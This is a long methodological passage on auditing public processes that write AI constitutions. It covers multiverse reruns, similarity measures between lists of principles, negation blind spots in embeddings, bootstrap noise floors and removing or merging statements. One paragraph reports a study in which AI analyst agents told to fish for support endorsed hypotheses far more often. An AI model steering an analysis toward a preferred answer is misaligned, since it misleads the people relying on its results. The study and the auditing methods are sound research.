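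Across the grid, S1, S2 and S3 have an inclusion share of 100%, S4 and S5 have 50%, and S6 has 0%. The convener's published list matches rerun 1, which includes S4 and leaves out S5 even though their shares are equal. "Never lie" has a share of 100%, but only four reruns offer it as a separate statement.

### Finding the choice that matters most

From an inclusion share of 50%, the auditor can tell that something is moving the statement in and out, but not what. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, find the cause by comparing runs that differ in only one choice. Changing only the clustering method makes S4 drop out in two of four comparisons (reruns 1 and 2, and 7 and 8) and has no effect on S4 in the other two (3 and 4, and 5 and 6).

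To turn this into a measure, let $f(c,b)$ be 1 if a rerun adopts S4 and 0 if it doesn't, where $c$ is the option for the choice under study and $b$ stands for all the other choices. Rewolinski and colleagues then calculate two quantities, shown here with the mean and the variance:

$$\text{total}=\operatorname{mean}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}_c f(c,b)\big],\qquad \text{main}=\operatorname{Var}_c\big[\operatorname{mean}_b f(c,b)\big]$$

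The main effect of a choice includes only what it does on average, while the total also includes what it does in combination with other choices. For S4 and the clustering method, the total is 0.125. The main effect is 0.0625, because S4 has an inclusion share of 75% under the original clustering and 25% under the other. Half of the clustering method's influence on S4 therefore depends on the convener's other choices. The merging rule and the number of places have the same figures for S4, so the changes in its inclusion can't be attributed to any single choice.

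The result for the whole list is different. Switching the merging rule removes S4 or S5 from the list in all four comparisons, while switching the clustering method swaps one for the other in only two. Changing the number of places necessarily alters the list too, since a list of five can't equal a list of four. An auditor of this consultation should look at the merging rule first.

As a shortcut, many analysts fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices. Rewolinski and colleagues use a made-up example with three choices to show how this can go wrong. Switching either of the first two raises or lowers a model's accuracy by 5 percentage points, depending on how the other is set. Switching the third always changes accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. The regression gives the first two an importance of zero, because their effects cancel out on average. On the real hurricane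 data, a regression explained only about half of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.49).

The method also works on grids with gaps. If the auditor can test the looser moderation policy with only one seed set, they should compare policies using only the combinations of other choices that were rerun under every policy, and note how much of the grid these reruns cover.

### When the grid is too large

Adding five choices with two options each would turn 288 combinations into 9,216, which can be too many to run if each one includes slow or expensive steps. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of a few thousand specifications. Fewer may be enough to estimate an inclusion share, since with 400 randomly drawn reruns, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Sampling saves little if the main expense is collecting new votes, because even a few reruns with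 new seeds require the same new voting process as the full set.

Fractional designs, long used in industrial experiments, choose the runs systematically. In the invented consultation, reruns 2, 3, 5 and 8 form a balanced half of the grid. Each option appears twice, and each pair of options from different choices appears once. In this half, S4 has an inclusion share of 25% and S5 has 75%. In the other half, reruns 1, 4, 6 and 7, the shares are reversed. Both halves are balanced, but both give the wrong shares because the choices interact. A fractional design is useful for finding the influential choices quickly, but the auditor should then run every combination of those choices.

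Changing one choice at a time from the convener's own settings takes even fewer reruns, 11 for the grid of 288. It can't detect interactions between choices because every change starts from the same settings. Rewolinski and colleagues mention an older method by Morris that makes the same one-step changes from many randomly chosen starting points and averages the results.

When each run takes a lot of computing, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend instead running a small set of the most important combinations. They also recommend reporting failed runs, which published papers usually leave out. In a consultation, the auditor should report a clustering run that never settles on stable groups as a failure, because leaving it out would give every inclusion share the wrong denominator.

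### Fixing the list before seeing results

An auditor can change an inclusion share just by adding a choice to the list of defensible ones. Suppose the auditor of the invented consultation decides that a cut-off of six places is also defensible. S4 and S5 are both adopted in all four new reruns, so the inclusion share of each rises from 50% to 67%, although the votes are the same. A convener who wants the result to look stable can add generous cut-offs, and a critic can add strict ones.

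Publishing the plan in advance limits this, but only if the plan covers the whole grid. Steegen and colleagues note that a researcher who commits to one analysis beforehand has still chosen it arbitrarily, and readers can't see what the other analyses would have shown. Simonsohn and colleagues propose committing to the full set of specifications instead. Short and colleagues would also include the reason for excluding each omitted combination. For a consultation, the plan should also specify how to count merged statements and how to measure the importance of each choice.

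*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses*, a 2025 tutorial, warns that whoever writes the list can add or leave out paths selectively, and proposes collecting the choices from many people. This suits a public consultation well, since the convener, its critics and some of the participants could each propose options before anyone sees a rerun. The grid would be larger, but the result would be harder to dismiss.

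### What a multiverse shows

Researchers disagree about how to read the results. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, call the two positions estimate-centric and specification-centric. On the estimate-centric view, the spread of results is meaningful in itself, so averaging the results or counting how many are significant makes sense. On the specification-centric view, a result is meaningful only together with the choices that produced it, and the purpose is to learn which choices matter.

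The dispute became heated over a study of political science by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who considered 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that many findings in the field were fragile. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, some because they broke the assumptions of the statistical method. When she removed most of these, the results became more stable. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that their method lets researchers see which assumptions matter most, a position that Linde and colleagues consider much closer to the specification-centric view.

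Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn against an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent result is the most likely to be right. The frequencies depend on which options the analysts listed, and many of the runs are nearly copies of one another. Readers can instead treat every result as possible, however rare, if they accept the choices behind it. Gelman also worked on the 2016 paper, and he and his co-authors now advise against taking multiverses too seriously as a way to settle a question. Two teams ran specification curves on the same surveys of teenagers and technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small, and the other found a substantial negative link for girls who use social media.

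Steegen et al. decline to set a threshold, but they suggest that the average p-value can represent a study whose author picked one of the listed options at random. Similarly, an inclusion share is the chance that a statement would be adopted if the convener had chosen at random among the combinations that offer it. That description is reasonable when the convener has no grounds for choosing, as with four groups or five, but poor when some options are clearly better than others.

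The two views give the same result for statements at the extremes. S1 has an inclusion share of 100% however the auditor weights the eight reruns, and S6 has 0%. Only the shares in between depend on the weights, and for those statements the auditor should report which choices put them on the list and which take them off. Those choices are hard to read off a specification curve, even with 144 specifications. Linde and colleagues instead draw a decision tree that splits the results by the most influential choice first and removes branches that explain little. In a version of the hurricane example with 144 specifications, the shortened tree explained 91% of the variation.

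### AI agents that build and run the grid

Until recently, analysts had to build these grids by hand. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents build them for 324 finance and accounting papers. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, rebuilt each paper's data, tried to reproduce its main estimate, and ran a median of 192 specifications per paper, 62,409 in all.

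The safeguards would also work well in a consultation. One agent lists the choices, and another rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, then finalizes the grid and the statistical test before any agent estimates an alternative. Agents that prepare the data may not look at the effect under study, and none may read published criticism of the paper. No agent checks its own work, and a script checks the files after every step. The auditing agents rejected 21% of the options as invalid. In the first round of checking the code for the grids, they found serious errors in 186 papers and critical ones in 49. Repairs removed all the critical errors, but 69 papers still had a serious one at the end.

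Gao and Xiao's main measure, which is close to an inclusion share, is the fraction of specifications in which the estimate keeps the published direction and has a p-value below 0.10. It averaged 25% among papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction. In 16% of these papers, a single choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another. The low average partly reflects the rebuilt data, since the agents reproduced only 42% of the original estimates. For the papers they did reproduce, the average was 41%.

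When analyses take little effort to run, it is also easier to get a preferred answer. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents three datasets with a hypothesis for each and varied the attitude described in the prompt. Of 4,946 runs, 67% passed a check by an AI auditor. Agents told to look for supporting evidence, by fishing for it if necessary, endorsed the hypothesis more often than agents told that it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Attitude still made a difference among the runs that passed the check. Only calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The models date from 2025, but guarding against this problem takes little effort. Anyone who uses AI agents to audit a consultation should publish the prompts, and the convener should not write them.

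Nobody appears to have published a multiverse analysis of a collective AI input process. The nearest work is *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), in which Ye, Huang and colleagues built a system that lays out the decisions behind a language model's answer and lets people change them. They tested it with 15 people, some of whom used it to write a specification of how an AI assistant should handle a controversial or risky request. Their system varies the assumptions and values behind an answer, whereas an audit would vary how a convener runs a public vote. With the data from the 2023 process, AI agents could probably already run the part of the grid that needs only stored votes.

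## Measuring how far two sets of principles differ

A grid of reruns produces many lists of rules, often worded differently and sometimes different in length. Inclusion shares describe only one statement at a time, so the auditor needs a measure of similarity to compare whole lists. Two lists can be close on one measure and far apart on another.

### Counting shared statements

Jaccard similarity is the number of statements on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

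$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The score runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. In the invented consultation, the convener adopts S1 to S4, and under the other clustering method S5 replaces S4. The two lists contain five different statements and share three of them, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

A score of 60% here means that each list shares 75% of its rules with the other. The score is lower than the shared fraction because replacing a rule counts twice, once for the rule removed and once for the rule added. Two lists of equal length with half their rules in common score 1/3.

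Jaccard similarity ignores statements that both lists leave out, which matters when there are many statements to choose from. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), a study of how people and language models label messages, coders chose from 72 labels and used about two per message. About 97% of the labels did not apply to a typical message, so a measure that counted shared absences would have made almost any two coders look alike.

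The same study also reports the share of each list that appears in the other, which helps when lists differ in length. Suppose one rerun adopts S1 to S4 and another adopts S1 to S5. The Jaccard score is 0.8, but the longer list contains 100% of the shorter one, so the lists differ only in S5.

### Matching by meaning

Now suppose that the clone "Never lie" takes second place and pushes out S4. The new list scores 3/5 against the original by wording, the same as when S5 replaced S4. The score by meaning is 3/4, because the new list has three ideas (honesty, simple explanations and neutrality) and the original has those three plus refusing illegal requests. The higher score is misleading by itself, since this list lost an idea and gained none, whereas replacing S4 with S5 added privacy. The auditor should report both scores and the number of distinct ideas on each list.

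Comparing two sets of principles requires deciding when two principles express the same idea. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), which compared themes written by people with themes written by language models, counted a match when the judges agreed that a theme covered more than half of the original's meaning. A separate score allowed several themes to cover one original together. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, but stating it lets others repeat the matching.

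The score also depends on how broad the ideas are. If a coder tags S1, S2 and S3 as "good answers" and both S4 and S5 as "preventing harm", swapping S4 for S5 no longer counts as a difference, and the score rises from 0.6 to 1. Similarly, in *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026), agreement between coders was higher for categories than for single items, and highest for whole domains. The study recommends reporting agreement at every level.

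When people do the matching, at least two of them should work independently and report how well they agreed. Krippendorff's alpha is a common statistic for this:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the coders had given out the same labels at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Correcting for chance matters a great deal in matching because nearly all pairs are unrelated. Comparing a list of 75 principles with a list of 58, for example, means judging 4,350 pairs. If two coders each mark 60 pairs as matches but share only 30 of them, they agree on 98.6% of all pairs, yet alpha is only about 0.49.

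Published studies can also have high percent agreement but a low alpha. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. For one study, they agreed on 90% of the texts, but alpha was 0.37. Unclear instructions can also lower agreement. When they rewrote the rules for another study with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

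They gave the same instructions to 13 language models. On the seven tasks where the three people agreed best, alpha among the people averaged 0.61. Alpha between the people and each model was between 0.47 and 0.64 for all but the oldest model. The models also tended to disagree with one another about the texts that divided the people. An auditor could therefore have several models judge all 4,350 pairs and send the disputed ones to human coders.

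Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range when texts stay ambiguous. For example, if the coders can't agree whether "Never lie" and "Tell the truth" are the same idea, the auditor can report an overlap of 0.6 to 0.75.

Some language models judge rules containing "not" poorly. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models disagreed 80% of the time with the statement that somebody should not rob a store. Leading commercial models did much better. Before trusting any judge, the auditor should give it some pairs of opposite rules and check that it distinguishes the two rules in each pair.

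### Embeddings and the word "not"

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar content. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

An auditor could count two statements as the same whenever the similarity of their embeddings passes a threshold, which takes seconds even for thousands of pairs. But Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) observe in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* that embeddings are much better at grouping texts by topic than at separating opposite opinions on a topic.

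Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether text embedding models distinguish a sentence from its negation. One example compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. People had rated the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. A widely used model, bge-large-en-v1.5, gave the paraphrase 0.89 and the negation 0.94. Of the nine models in the example, eight rated the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and one scored the two equally.

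Cao then ran the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs. Among pairs people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 52% of cases, averaged over the models. Among pairs rated above 0.8, this happened in about 23% of cases. A threshold loose enough to accept paraphrases will therefore also accept many opposites. For example, "The AI should report illegal activity" and "The AI should not report illegal activity" could easily count as one shared principle.

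Similarity scores can be even less reliable for long sentences, because one small word changes little of the text. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding two harmless words to a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

Newer models still have the problem. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested how well embedding models find arguments for or against a claim. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments retrieved with Qwen3-Embedding-8B were about the right claim but on the wrong side. Yet in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), the same model scores 88.5 on a set of ten general similarity tests, level with the large language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. A good score on such tests evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can tell a rule from its opposite.

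Further training reduced the wrong-side rate to 2%, but the model then became less sensitive to the topic. On another test set, the share of retrieved arguments that took the right side of an unrelated claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

Thresholds don't carry over from one embedding model to another either. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (2026) compares descriptions of ethical theories with the European Union's AI Act. With one model, the highest similarity between a theory and the Act was 0.44. With two others, every similarity was between 0.918 and 0.949. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore match no theory to the Act with the first model and every theory with the other two. Embeddings are safest for shortlisting pairs of rules that may be related. People or a tested language model can then classify each pair as agreeing, conflicting or merely sharing a subject.

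### Order and weight

Jaccard similarity ignores the order of a list. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same $n$ items by looking at every pair of items:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. If S4 and S5 swap places in the ranking of six statements, 14 of the 15 pairs keep their order, so tau is 13/15, or 0.87. Tau is also 0.87 if S1 and S2 swap places, although that swap does not change the adopted list.

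*Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) identifies two limits of tau: it gives every rank the same importance, and it requires both rankings to contain the same items. After somebody adds "Never lie", the auditor can calculate tau only for the six original statements. Their order hasn't changed, so tau is a perfect 1 even though S4 has lost its place.

Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, can compare rankings that share only some items. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the formula:

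$$\mathrm{RBO}=\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}A_d\,p^d$$

$A_d$ is the fraction of the top $d$ items that the two rankings have in common. The persistence $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight falls down the list. Heavy weight at the top suits a search engine, whose users mostly read the first few results, but a constitution changes when an item crosses the cut-off. With $p$ at 0.9, swapping S1 and S2 lowers RBO to 0.90 even though the rules stay the same, while swapping S4 and S5, which changes the rules, lowers it only to 0.98.

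Corsi and Urbano show that breaking ties by an item's identification number makes two rankings look more alike than they are, because the tied items then appear in the same order in both. An audit would overstate similarity in the same way if its software ordered tied statements by number. One of Corsi and Urbano's versions of RBO instead averages over every possible order of the tied items.

Some public processes divide a budget instead of choosing a list, and a developer could similarly give each principle a share of the training. Total variation distance measures how much of the budget has to move to turn one division into the other:

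$$\mathrm{TV}(x,y)=\frac12\sum_i|x_i-y_i|$$

Suppose training uses four rules equally often. Replacing S4 with S5 moves a quarter of the weight, so the distance is 0.25. If "Never lie" replaces S4 instead, honesty goes from a quarter of the training to half and refusing illegal requests goes from a quarter to nothing, so the distance is again 0.25. Jaccard similarity can't measure the doubled weight on honesty. Constitutions often repeat themselves in this way, and Huang and colleagues note that the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's.

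The table compares three changes to the invented list. The RBO values are calculated on the assumption that the two rankings would continue in the same way beyond the last statement.

| Change | Jaccard, wording | Jaccard, meaning | Tau | RBO, $p=0.9$ | TV, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 replaces S4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| "Never lie" pushes out S4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
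| S1 and S2 change places | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0 |

A high score means similar lists in every column except the last, where 0 means no difference.

Total variation treats any two different rules as equally far apart. Optimal transport takes into account how far apart they are. It finds the cheapest way to turn one set of weights into the other, where the cost of each move is the weight moved times the distance between the two rules:

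$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,c_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j T_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}=y_j$$

$T_{ij}$ is the weight moved from rule $i$ on the old list to rule $j$ on the new one, and $c_{ij}$ is the distance between them, usually one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If the distance between any two different rules were 1, the result would equal total variation.

This avoids having to set a threshold for "the same idea". Suppose S5 is at a distance of 0.5 from S4 and a paraphrase of S4 is at 0.08. Moving a quarter of the weight from S4 to S5 then adds 0.125 to the total, while moving it to the paraphrase adds only 0.02. But the opposite of S4, "Never refuse illegal requests", might be at 0.05 and add 0.0125, less than the paraphrase. An auditor who sees only the total cannot notice this. It is safer to take the distances from human coders or a tested judge.

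All these measures compare texts, and none predicts how differently two trained models would behave. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports that lists of principles with quite different content can reproduce people's choices between responses about equally well.

### The 50% overlap in Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues compared the public's constitution with Anthropic's by hand. They independently gave each principle a tag of one or two words, such as "objectivity", looked for overlapping principles, and settled borderline cases by consensus. They found roughly 50% overlap in concepts. In one borderline case, they matched the public's principle against sexual harassment to an Anthropic principle against responses that are "negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". Anthropic published both lists with the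 overlapping public principles in bold, so readers can check the matches.

Huang and colleagues don't give an agreement statistic or explain what the 50% is a percentage of, and different readings could imply quite different amounts of overlap. Suppose each constitution contained 95 distinct concepts. If half of the concepts on each list also appeared on the other, they would share about 48 and the Jaccard score would be 1/3. A Jaccard score of 0.5 would require about 63 shared concepts. The percentage may also depend on which list it is calculated from, because several of Anthropic's principles about harmlessness could match a single public one.

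Broad tags probably raise the figure, as do the seed statements based on Anthropic's constitution and vague principles such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which could match almost anything. It would help to know how much two public constitutions produced by the same process overlap, but nobody appears to have measured this.

### What chance would produce

Two lists of $k$ statements, each drawn at random from the same menu of $n$, share $k^2/n$ statements on average. For two lists of 95 from a menu of 275, that is about 33 shared statements, which gives a Jaccard score of about 0.21.

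However, the 95 in the 2023 process were ideas, and the number of statements above the cut-off was probably higher. If 130 statements passed, two random lists of that length would share about 61 statements and score 0.31. The auditor should calculate the baseline from the number of statements actually adopted.

On a small menu, chance alone produces high scores. Any two lists of four from the six invented statements must share at least two, and random lists have an average Jaccard score of 0.52. The 0.6 for swapping S4 and S5 is barely above that. Kuncheva's index, which *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes as one of the two most widely accepted measures for such lists, corrects for this:

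$$K=\frac{rn-k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

Here $r$ is the number of shared statements. Identical lists score 1, and lists that overlap only as much as chance predicts score 0. The swap scores 0.25. The index requires lists of equal length from the same menu, so it can't measure the overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's.

Chance is also a very low standard. Some statements are popular with nearly everyone, so even a careless process would usually beat a random draw.

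### The noise floor

A more demanding comparison is with the noise floor, the difference that appears between results even when nobody changes any choice. The auditor can estimate it with a bootstrap, which *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem* (2014) applies to votes. For the invented consultation, the auditor draws 200 people at random from the 200 participants, putting each one back before the next draw, so some people appear several times and others not at all. The auditor then groups the voters, scores the statements and applies the cut-off as before, and repeats the whole procedure perhaps a thousand times. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses the same method to test which medical predictors a model selects, and averages the Jaccard score over all pairs of the lists it produces.

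The auditor should resample whole participants rather than individual votes, because one person's votes are related to one another. The auditor also needs to recalculate the opinion groups for each resample. In a Polis consultation, the groups need recalculating even for the original result, because Gelauff found that the groups in an exported file can't be reproduced from the votes. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so its groups partly depend on the history of the conversation. The auditor can decide once which statements mean the same and apply those decisions to every resample, since nobody can merge statements by hand a thousand times.

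For a single GAC score, a formula gives a quick approximation of the standard error if the groups stay fixed:

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx \mathrm{GAC}\times\sqrt{\sum_g\frac{1-P_g}{P_g\,N_g}}$$

$P_g$ is the share of group $g$ that agrees, and $N_g$ is the number of its members who voted on the statement. The result is 0.042 for S4 and 0.047 for S5, while their scores differ by 0.009. If people's answers to different statements were unrelated, S5 would score higher than S4 in about 44% of resamples.

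On the same assumptions, only about half of the resamples would reproduce the convener's list of four. Two resampled lists would be identical about 40% of the time, and their average Jaccard score would be roughly 0.76. If the convener repeated the consultation with new seed statements and new participants, and S5 replaced S4, the score would be 0.6. That would be no evidence that the seeds mattered, because changing the participants alone would often have the same effect.

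A rerun on the stored votes needs a different interpretation because the participants are the same. If the auditor changes only the clustering method and S5 replaces S4, the clustering method certainly caused the change. Comparing the change with the noise floor then shows how large it is. Here, the choice of method matters about as much as chance differences in who took part.

The standard errors for S4 and S5 are close to the rough figure of 0.05 for the 2023 process, calculated by assuming about 139 votes per statement. Since Polis spreads votes unevenly, some statements would have had far fewer. A statement with 50 votes and 85% support in both groups would have a standard error of about 0.09, so its place on the list would be much less certain.

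A bootstrap doesn't capture all the randomness in a consultation. It keeps the menu of statements fixed, but different participants would have submitted different statements, which would have changed what later participants saw. The noise floor for a comparison of seed statements is therefore probably higher than the bootstrap estimate. Running each seed set more than once would measure it directly.

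A comparison that uses language models as judges should also measure how often a judge disagrees with itself. Clifford and colleagues had different models decide which of two responses a given principle favours. When two models both thought the principle applied, they chose the same response about 73% of the time. One model agreed with itself only about 81% of the time when it repeated the task, so changing models accounts for only about 8 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement between models.

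## Removing, restoring and merging statements

Deleting a statement from a Polis consultation can affect whether the convener adopts another, even though participants judge statements one at a time. This can happen in four ways.

If the convener adopts a fixed number of statements, deleting an adopted one lets in the next one down. In the invented consultation, deleting S2, "Explain simply", lets in S5, "Protect privacy", although nobody has changed their mind about privacy. Adding a statement can push another out, as the clone "Never lie" does to S4, "Refuse illegal requests". A fixed cut-off score avoids this. At 0.745, S4 passes and S5 fails however many other statements there are.

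Adding or removing a statement can change the opinion groups, because the software sorts people by their votes on all the statements. Suppose that without S6, "Respect free speech", the software sorts the voters as the second clustering method did in the grid of eight reruns. Removing S6 would then move S5 into fourth place ahead of S4, even though S6 had the lowest score of the six statements.

A statement can affect which other statements people see, because someone who votes on it may leave before reaching another. The statements people read also affect what they write themselves.

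Finally, a statement can change how people answer other statements, as in the earlier example where an extreme statement made "Protect privacy" look moderate.

| Effect on the other statements | Can a rerun on stored votes test it? |
|---|---|
| Takes up a place | Yes |
| Changes the opinion groups | Yes |
| Changes what people see | No |
| Changes how people answer | No |

### What people get to see

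Grossi distinguishes platforms that show everybody the same ranking of ideas, such as LiquidFeedback, from platforms that send different ideas to different people, such as Polis. On both, a new statement takes attention away from the old ones. On Polis, it is possible to work out how much from the full formula that Gelauff gives for choosing the next statement. Each statement has a weight $w$, and a statement with twice the weight of another is twice as likely to come up next:

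$$w=\left[(1-p)\,(E+1)\,a\,\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-n/5}\right)\right]^2,\qquad a=\frac{n_{\text{agree}}+1}{n+2},\qquad p=\frac{n_{\text{pass}}+1}{n+2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of votes on the statement so far, and $n_{\text{agree}}$ and $n_{\text{pass}}$ are the numbers of agree and pass votes. $E$ is the statement's distance from the centre of the opinion map, which is larger for statements that separate the groups. The last factor, the bonus for new statements, starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten. If two statements have the same $E$, a new one is about ten times as likely to come up as one with 20 evenly divided votes.

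Passes lower a statement's weight more than disagreements do. For example, a statement with 10 agreements and 10 disagreements is 3.6 times as likely to come up next as one with 10 agreements and 10 passes.

A longer list of statements also means fewer votes on each one. In the 2023 process, statements received about 139 votes each on average. If CIP had accepted all 1,127 submissions, the same votes would have averaged 34 per statement, and the standard errors would have roughly doubled. People might have voted more, but probably not much more. Across Gelauff's conversations, having 10% more statements was associated with only about 2% more votes per participant.

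This matters less when there are few statements. Gelauff found that some conversations were "exhaustible", meaning that participants could vote on nearly all the statements. The median participant in those conversations voted on 93% of the statements, compared with 15% in open-ended conversations. The invented consultation is exhaustible, since everyone votes on all six statements, while the 2023 process was open-ended.

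An auditor who wants to simulate the effect of a deletion on what people saw needs to know when the consultation took place, because Polis has changed how it selects statements to show. It chose them with equal probability until January 2018, and a bug made it do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. The auditor also has to guess how people would have voted on statements they never saw, so the simulation's results are weaker evidence than a new vote.

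### How other statements change the answers

Pew Research Center describes two kinds of order effect in surveys. Asking one question before another can make people's answers to the two differ more (a contrast effect) or make them more alike (an assimilation effect).

The surrounding questions can substantially change how people answer a question. *Using Randomization to Learn About Framing Effects on LGBTQ Rights Questions* (Greenberg, Huff and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 telephone survey that accidentally asked the same Americans twice whether a small business should be able to refuse service to gay or lesbian people on religious grounds. 38% said yes when the question appeared among others about LGBTQ issues, compared with 30% when it appeared among questions about refusing service to African Americans, Jews, Muslims and others. About 29% of respondents answered inconsistently.

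The survey randomized the order of questions within each set. Among people who heard the question first in its set, support was nearly the same in both sets, at 42% and 40%. In the second set, support was 24% to 31% among people who first heard the same question about another group. The response options differed between the two sets, but the similar results when the question came first suggest that this made little difference.

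Polis also shows statements in a partly random order. This stops any one position from distorting the total, but the result can still depend on which statements are in the set. The 30% was already an average over random orders, and it would have been different with different questions. But most of the other questions in the first set had no clear effect. Only one, about which bathrooms transgender people may use, significantly lowered support when it came first.

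The effects were smaller in a survey about AI regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents answered blocks of questions on the workplace, policing and warfare in random order. The estimated effect of government regulation on their answers shifted by 4 percentage points when a block came second and by 3 points when it came third. The effect of a safety objective did not clearly change. Even a 3-point shift can change which statements make a list. In the invented consultation, S5 replaces S4 if support for S5 in group B rises from 77% to 80%.

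Polis exports record the time of each vote, so the auditor can compare people who saw an extreme statement before a moderate one with everyone else who voted on the moderate one. This gives some evidence of whether seeing the extreme statement affects votes on the moderate one, but the 2023 data are too sparse to test individual pairs of statements this way. If each statement had 139 voters drawn at random from 1,002, only about 19 people would have voted on both, and about ten of them would have seen the extreme one first. The standard error of the comparison would be about 12 points.

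A better test is to assign new participants at random to menus with and without the statement. If another statement has 85% support, the auditor needs about 1,250 votes on it from each menu to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point change in that support.

### Leaving statements out

Leave-one-out is the ablation that needs the least computation. The auditor deletes one statement's column from the vote matrix, sorts the voters again, recalculates the scores and applies the cut-off, then puts the column back and deletes the next one. With 275 statements, this takes 275 short reruns.

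When the list has a fixed number of places, some changes are automatic. In the invented consultation, deleting any of the four adopted statements lets in S5, provided the opinion groups stay the same. The auditor should therefore compare each new list with the one that would result from moving the next statement up. Deleting a statement that was not adopted is more revealing because it frees no place, so if the list changes, the opinion groups must have changed.

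Leave-one-out testing can also make an idea look safer than it is. If the list contains both "Tell the truth" and "Never lie", deleting either one leaves the other, so honesty is removed only when both are deleted. Huang and colleagues list ten statements about objectivity and lack of bias that passed the cut-off in 2023, so removing any one of them would have had little effect on the content of the constitution. The auditor should also leave out whole themes, and decide which statements belong to each theme before looking at the results.

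The seed statements are another natural set to remove together. Gelauff's data, about 6.9 million votes from 119 Polis conversations, give some idea of what to expect. Gelauff searched online for Polis exports, removed duplicates and kept the conversations that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period.

In these conversations, the opening seeds drew less agreement than the participants' own statements. Among statements with at least seven votes from people other than the author, 70.1% of the opening seeds and 84.2% of the accepted participant statements won majority agreement. Disagreements made up 29.4% of the votes on opening seeds and 17.0% on participants' statements. Part of the gap may come from moderation, since conveners had already removed many participant statements. Gelauff also leaves open whether conveners choose more divisive wording or participants adapt theirs to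 what the majority will accept.

Removing the seeds will therefore often free fewer places than removing the same number of participants' statements. But it may change the opinion groups more, because divisive statements help the software tell people apart. Rerunning the analysis on the stored votes with statements removed can measure both effects, but not what participants would have written without the seeds.

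### Undoing merges

To reverse a merge, the auditor splits the combined rule back into the original statements and applies the cut-off to each. Huang and colleagues make this easy by printing the statements they merged next to the results.

Reversing a merge can reveal changes in meaning. In 2023, participants voted on three statements saying that the AI should not say racist or sexist things, encourage racism, or discriminate on race or sexual preference. The merged version also prohibits encouraging sexist things, which was in none of the three. Participants did not vote on that addition, though most people would probably have agreed with it.

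Merging also changes how much weight an idea gets. The team merged the ten statements about objectivity into four principles. If training uses each of the 75 principles equally often, those four account for about 5% of training. Splitting them back into ten and leaving the rest of the list unchanged would raise their share to about 12%.

The result can also depend on whether statements are merged before or after the cut-off is applied. The team applied the cut-off first. Suppose two statements mean the same thing and, in each group, nine of the ten people who voted on each statement agreed with it. Each statement scores 0.694 and misses the cut-off of 0.723. If the team had merged them before scoring, and nobody had voted on both, the combined statement would have 20 votes from each group and score 0.746, enough to pass. An auditor should try both orders, particularly for ideas that several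 people submitted late in the process.

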